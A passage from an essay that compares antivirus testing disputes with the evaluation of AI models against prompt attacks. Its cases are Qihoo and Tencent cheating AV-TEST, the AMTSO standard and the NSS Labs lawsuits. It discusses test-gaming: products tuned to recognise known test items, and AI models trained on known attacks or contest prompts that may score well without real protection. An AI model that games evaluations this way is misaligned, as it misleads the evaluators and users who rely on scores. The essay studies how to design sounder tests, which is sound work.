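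The difference mattered for rankings. Qihoo had just tied for first place in an AV-TEST comparison, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

Qihoo confirmed the different configuration after several requests but denied cheating. It said it had declared the configuration when it submitted the software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. It also argued that the labs' methods reflected the habits of Western users, and it withdrew from the tests. The scores applied to users who switched on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but not to most people, who never change the default settings.

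The labs got the software from Qihoo because it wasn't widely available outside China, according to Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat*. Downloading it from Qihoo's website might not have helped, because the labs also found the test configuration on parts of the site that seemed public.

A second case followed within days. AV-TEST had noticed that the speed scores of another Chinese company, Tencent, had suddenly improved. Marx explained in techpartner.news' *Second Chinese security vendor caught cheating* that Tencent's product recognised the programs in the speed test by name and skipped them. The list of names grew each month to match the next test. When AV-TEST renamed the programs, the product slowed down significantly.

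Buying a copy of Tencent's antivirus software in a shop wouldn't have exposed the cheating, because all recent public versions contained the changes, according to The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015). The tester had to change the test, and rewording known attacks on an AI model serves the same purpose, although a model may fail on the new wording even if its developer didn't intend to cheat.

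Qihoo later returned. By October 2017, AV-TEST was certifying Qihoo's default engine separately from a version that used engines from Avira and Bitdefender. AI evaluators could likewise list a model twice, once with its optional filters and once without.

### AMTSO and the NSS Labs lawsuits

AMTSO, a nonprofit founded in 2008, includes both vendors and testers. Its original principles required testers to check that their samples were malicious and to be open about their methods, according to eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*. AMTSO adopted its first formal testing standard in May 2018. A tester that follows the standard notifies vendors before a test and publishes a detailed plan, so that the vendors can point out problems in the design.

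NSS Labs, a testing firm in Texas, thought vendors were using the standard to avoid tests they disliked. It was already in a dispute with the security company CrowdStrike, which had asked a court in 2017 to stop NSS Labs from publishing a report that gave CrowdStrike's Falcon product a "caution" rating. CrowdStrike said the testing was faulty and incomplete. The judge refused the request, and NSS Labs published the report, according to TechTarget.

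Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* reports that NSS Labs also tested copies of Falcon that it had obtained through a reseller. That made it harder for CrowdStrike to supply a special version, but it didn't guarantee a sound test. NSS Labs retracted its results and apologised as part of a settlement. Because the apology was negotiated, it is weaker evidence that the test was flawed than an outside expert's finding would have been.

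In September 2018, NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under antitrust law. It alleged that the vendors were boycotting testers that rejected the AMTSO standard. It also objected to licences that banned customers from testing a product without the vendor's consent.

AMTSO asked the court to dismiss the main claims, citing a law that gives standards bodies some protection if they balance the interests of different groups. AMTSO admitted that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court not to assume that AMTSO qualified. It pointed out that one dominant group can reach a voting threshold of, say, 70% without any of the others agreeing. An AI testing standard would have the same weakness if the ranked developers held most of the votes.

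The court dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown how the alleged boycott harmed the market, according to TechTarget. NSS Labs filed a new version in October and dropped it in December, so the case ended without a trial on whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

### Remedies that lasted

Many testers now use live threats. AVLab (2025), for example, takes malware from real web addresses and imitates a person browsing the internet. Antivirus makers may have seen some of this malware, but they have had much less time to prepare for it than they had with the WildList.

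Virus Bulletin also renews its samples frequently. Under its procedures, if it has to show a vendor some of them while fixing a technical fault, it may postpone the test until it has samples the vendor doesn't know. An AI evaluator could apply the same rule after sending a developer any of its attacks.

The same procedures favour publicly available versions with settings close to the defaults, and require the report to disclose any important exception. A vendor also can't withdraw its product once data collection has started, so it can't hide a bad result.

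Antivirus testers also still publish their test plans. In its plan for VB100 in 2026, Virus Bulletin (2025) promises vendors at least ten days' notice, a chance to check how it has set up their product, and at least a week to dispute the results. It also states that it has disclosed how it funds the test. Vendors learn from the notice when the test will happen, but they don't get the samples with it.

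### Disputes that did not end

The ranked companies still supply test material. The WildList no longer exists, and AMTSO halted a successor after trials in 2024 and 2025. But AMTSO's *The Real Time Threat List (RTTL)* (2025) describes another shared collection, which supports test labs as well as vendors. Members must upload at least 200 samples a day for full access. This gives the contributing companies similar exposure, but a small company that finds less malware may not qualify.

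Testers still earn money from the companies they test. Vendors pay to take part in VB100, and AV-TEST sells daily collections of new malware. It advertises one collection as a way to improve Android scanners, and it can filter another to remove samples the customer's product already detects. Selling these collections is very close to Gray Swan's business. Decades of antivirus testing haven't produced a way to fund it that satisfies everyone.

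### Where the comparison fails

Criminals make malware for their own purposes, so a sample from an infected computer shows that someone is using that malware. A product that detects widespread malware is protecting people, even if the vendor had the sample before the test. Many attacks on AI models come from contestants who want a prize, and perhaps nobody will ever use them outside the contest. Blocking those attacks may improve a model's score without preventing any harm.

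Real attackers also supply antivirus testers with far more material than contests supply to AI evaluators. AV-Comparatives could choose 27,271 widespread samples from about a week of new malware. Gray Swan's 2026 competition took three weeks to produce 8,648 successful attacks, many of them related. To test only on live threats, an AI evaluator would have to find enough planted instructions in real web pages and emails. Contests would still be useful for anticipating attacks that criminals haven't tried.

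Marx and Dessmann note that malware writers may also keep adjusting a new file until antivirus products stop detecting it, before any tester sees it. The writers probably focus most on popular products, which would make new malware unusually hard for those products to detect. Arena contestants adapt their attacks too, but the organisers decide which models they face, what counts as success and how long they have.

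The drop from 97.5% to 50% doesn't predict how AI models will do on new attacks either. An antivirus maker can add a known file to a list without getting any better at detecting the next one. Training a model on known attacks, however, may teach it a rule that also works on new ones.
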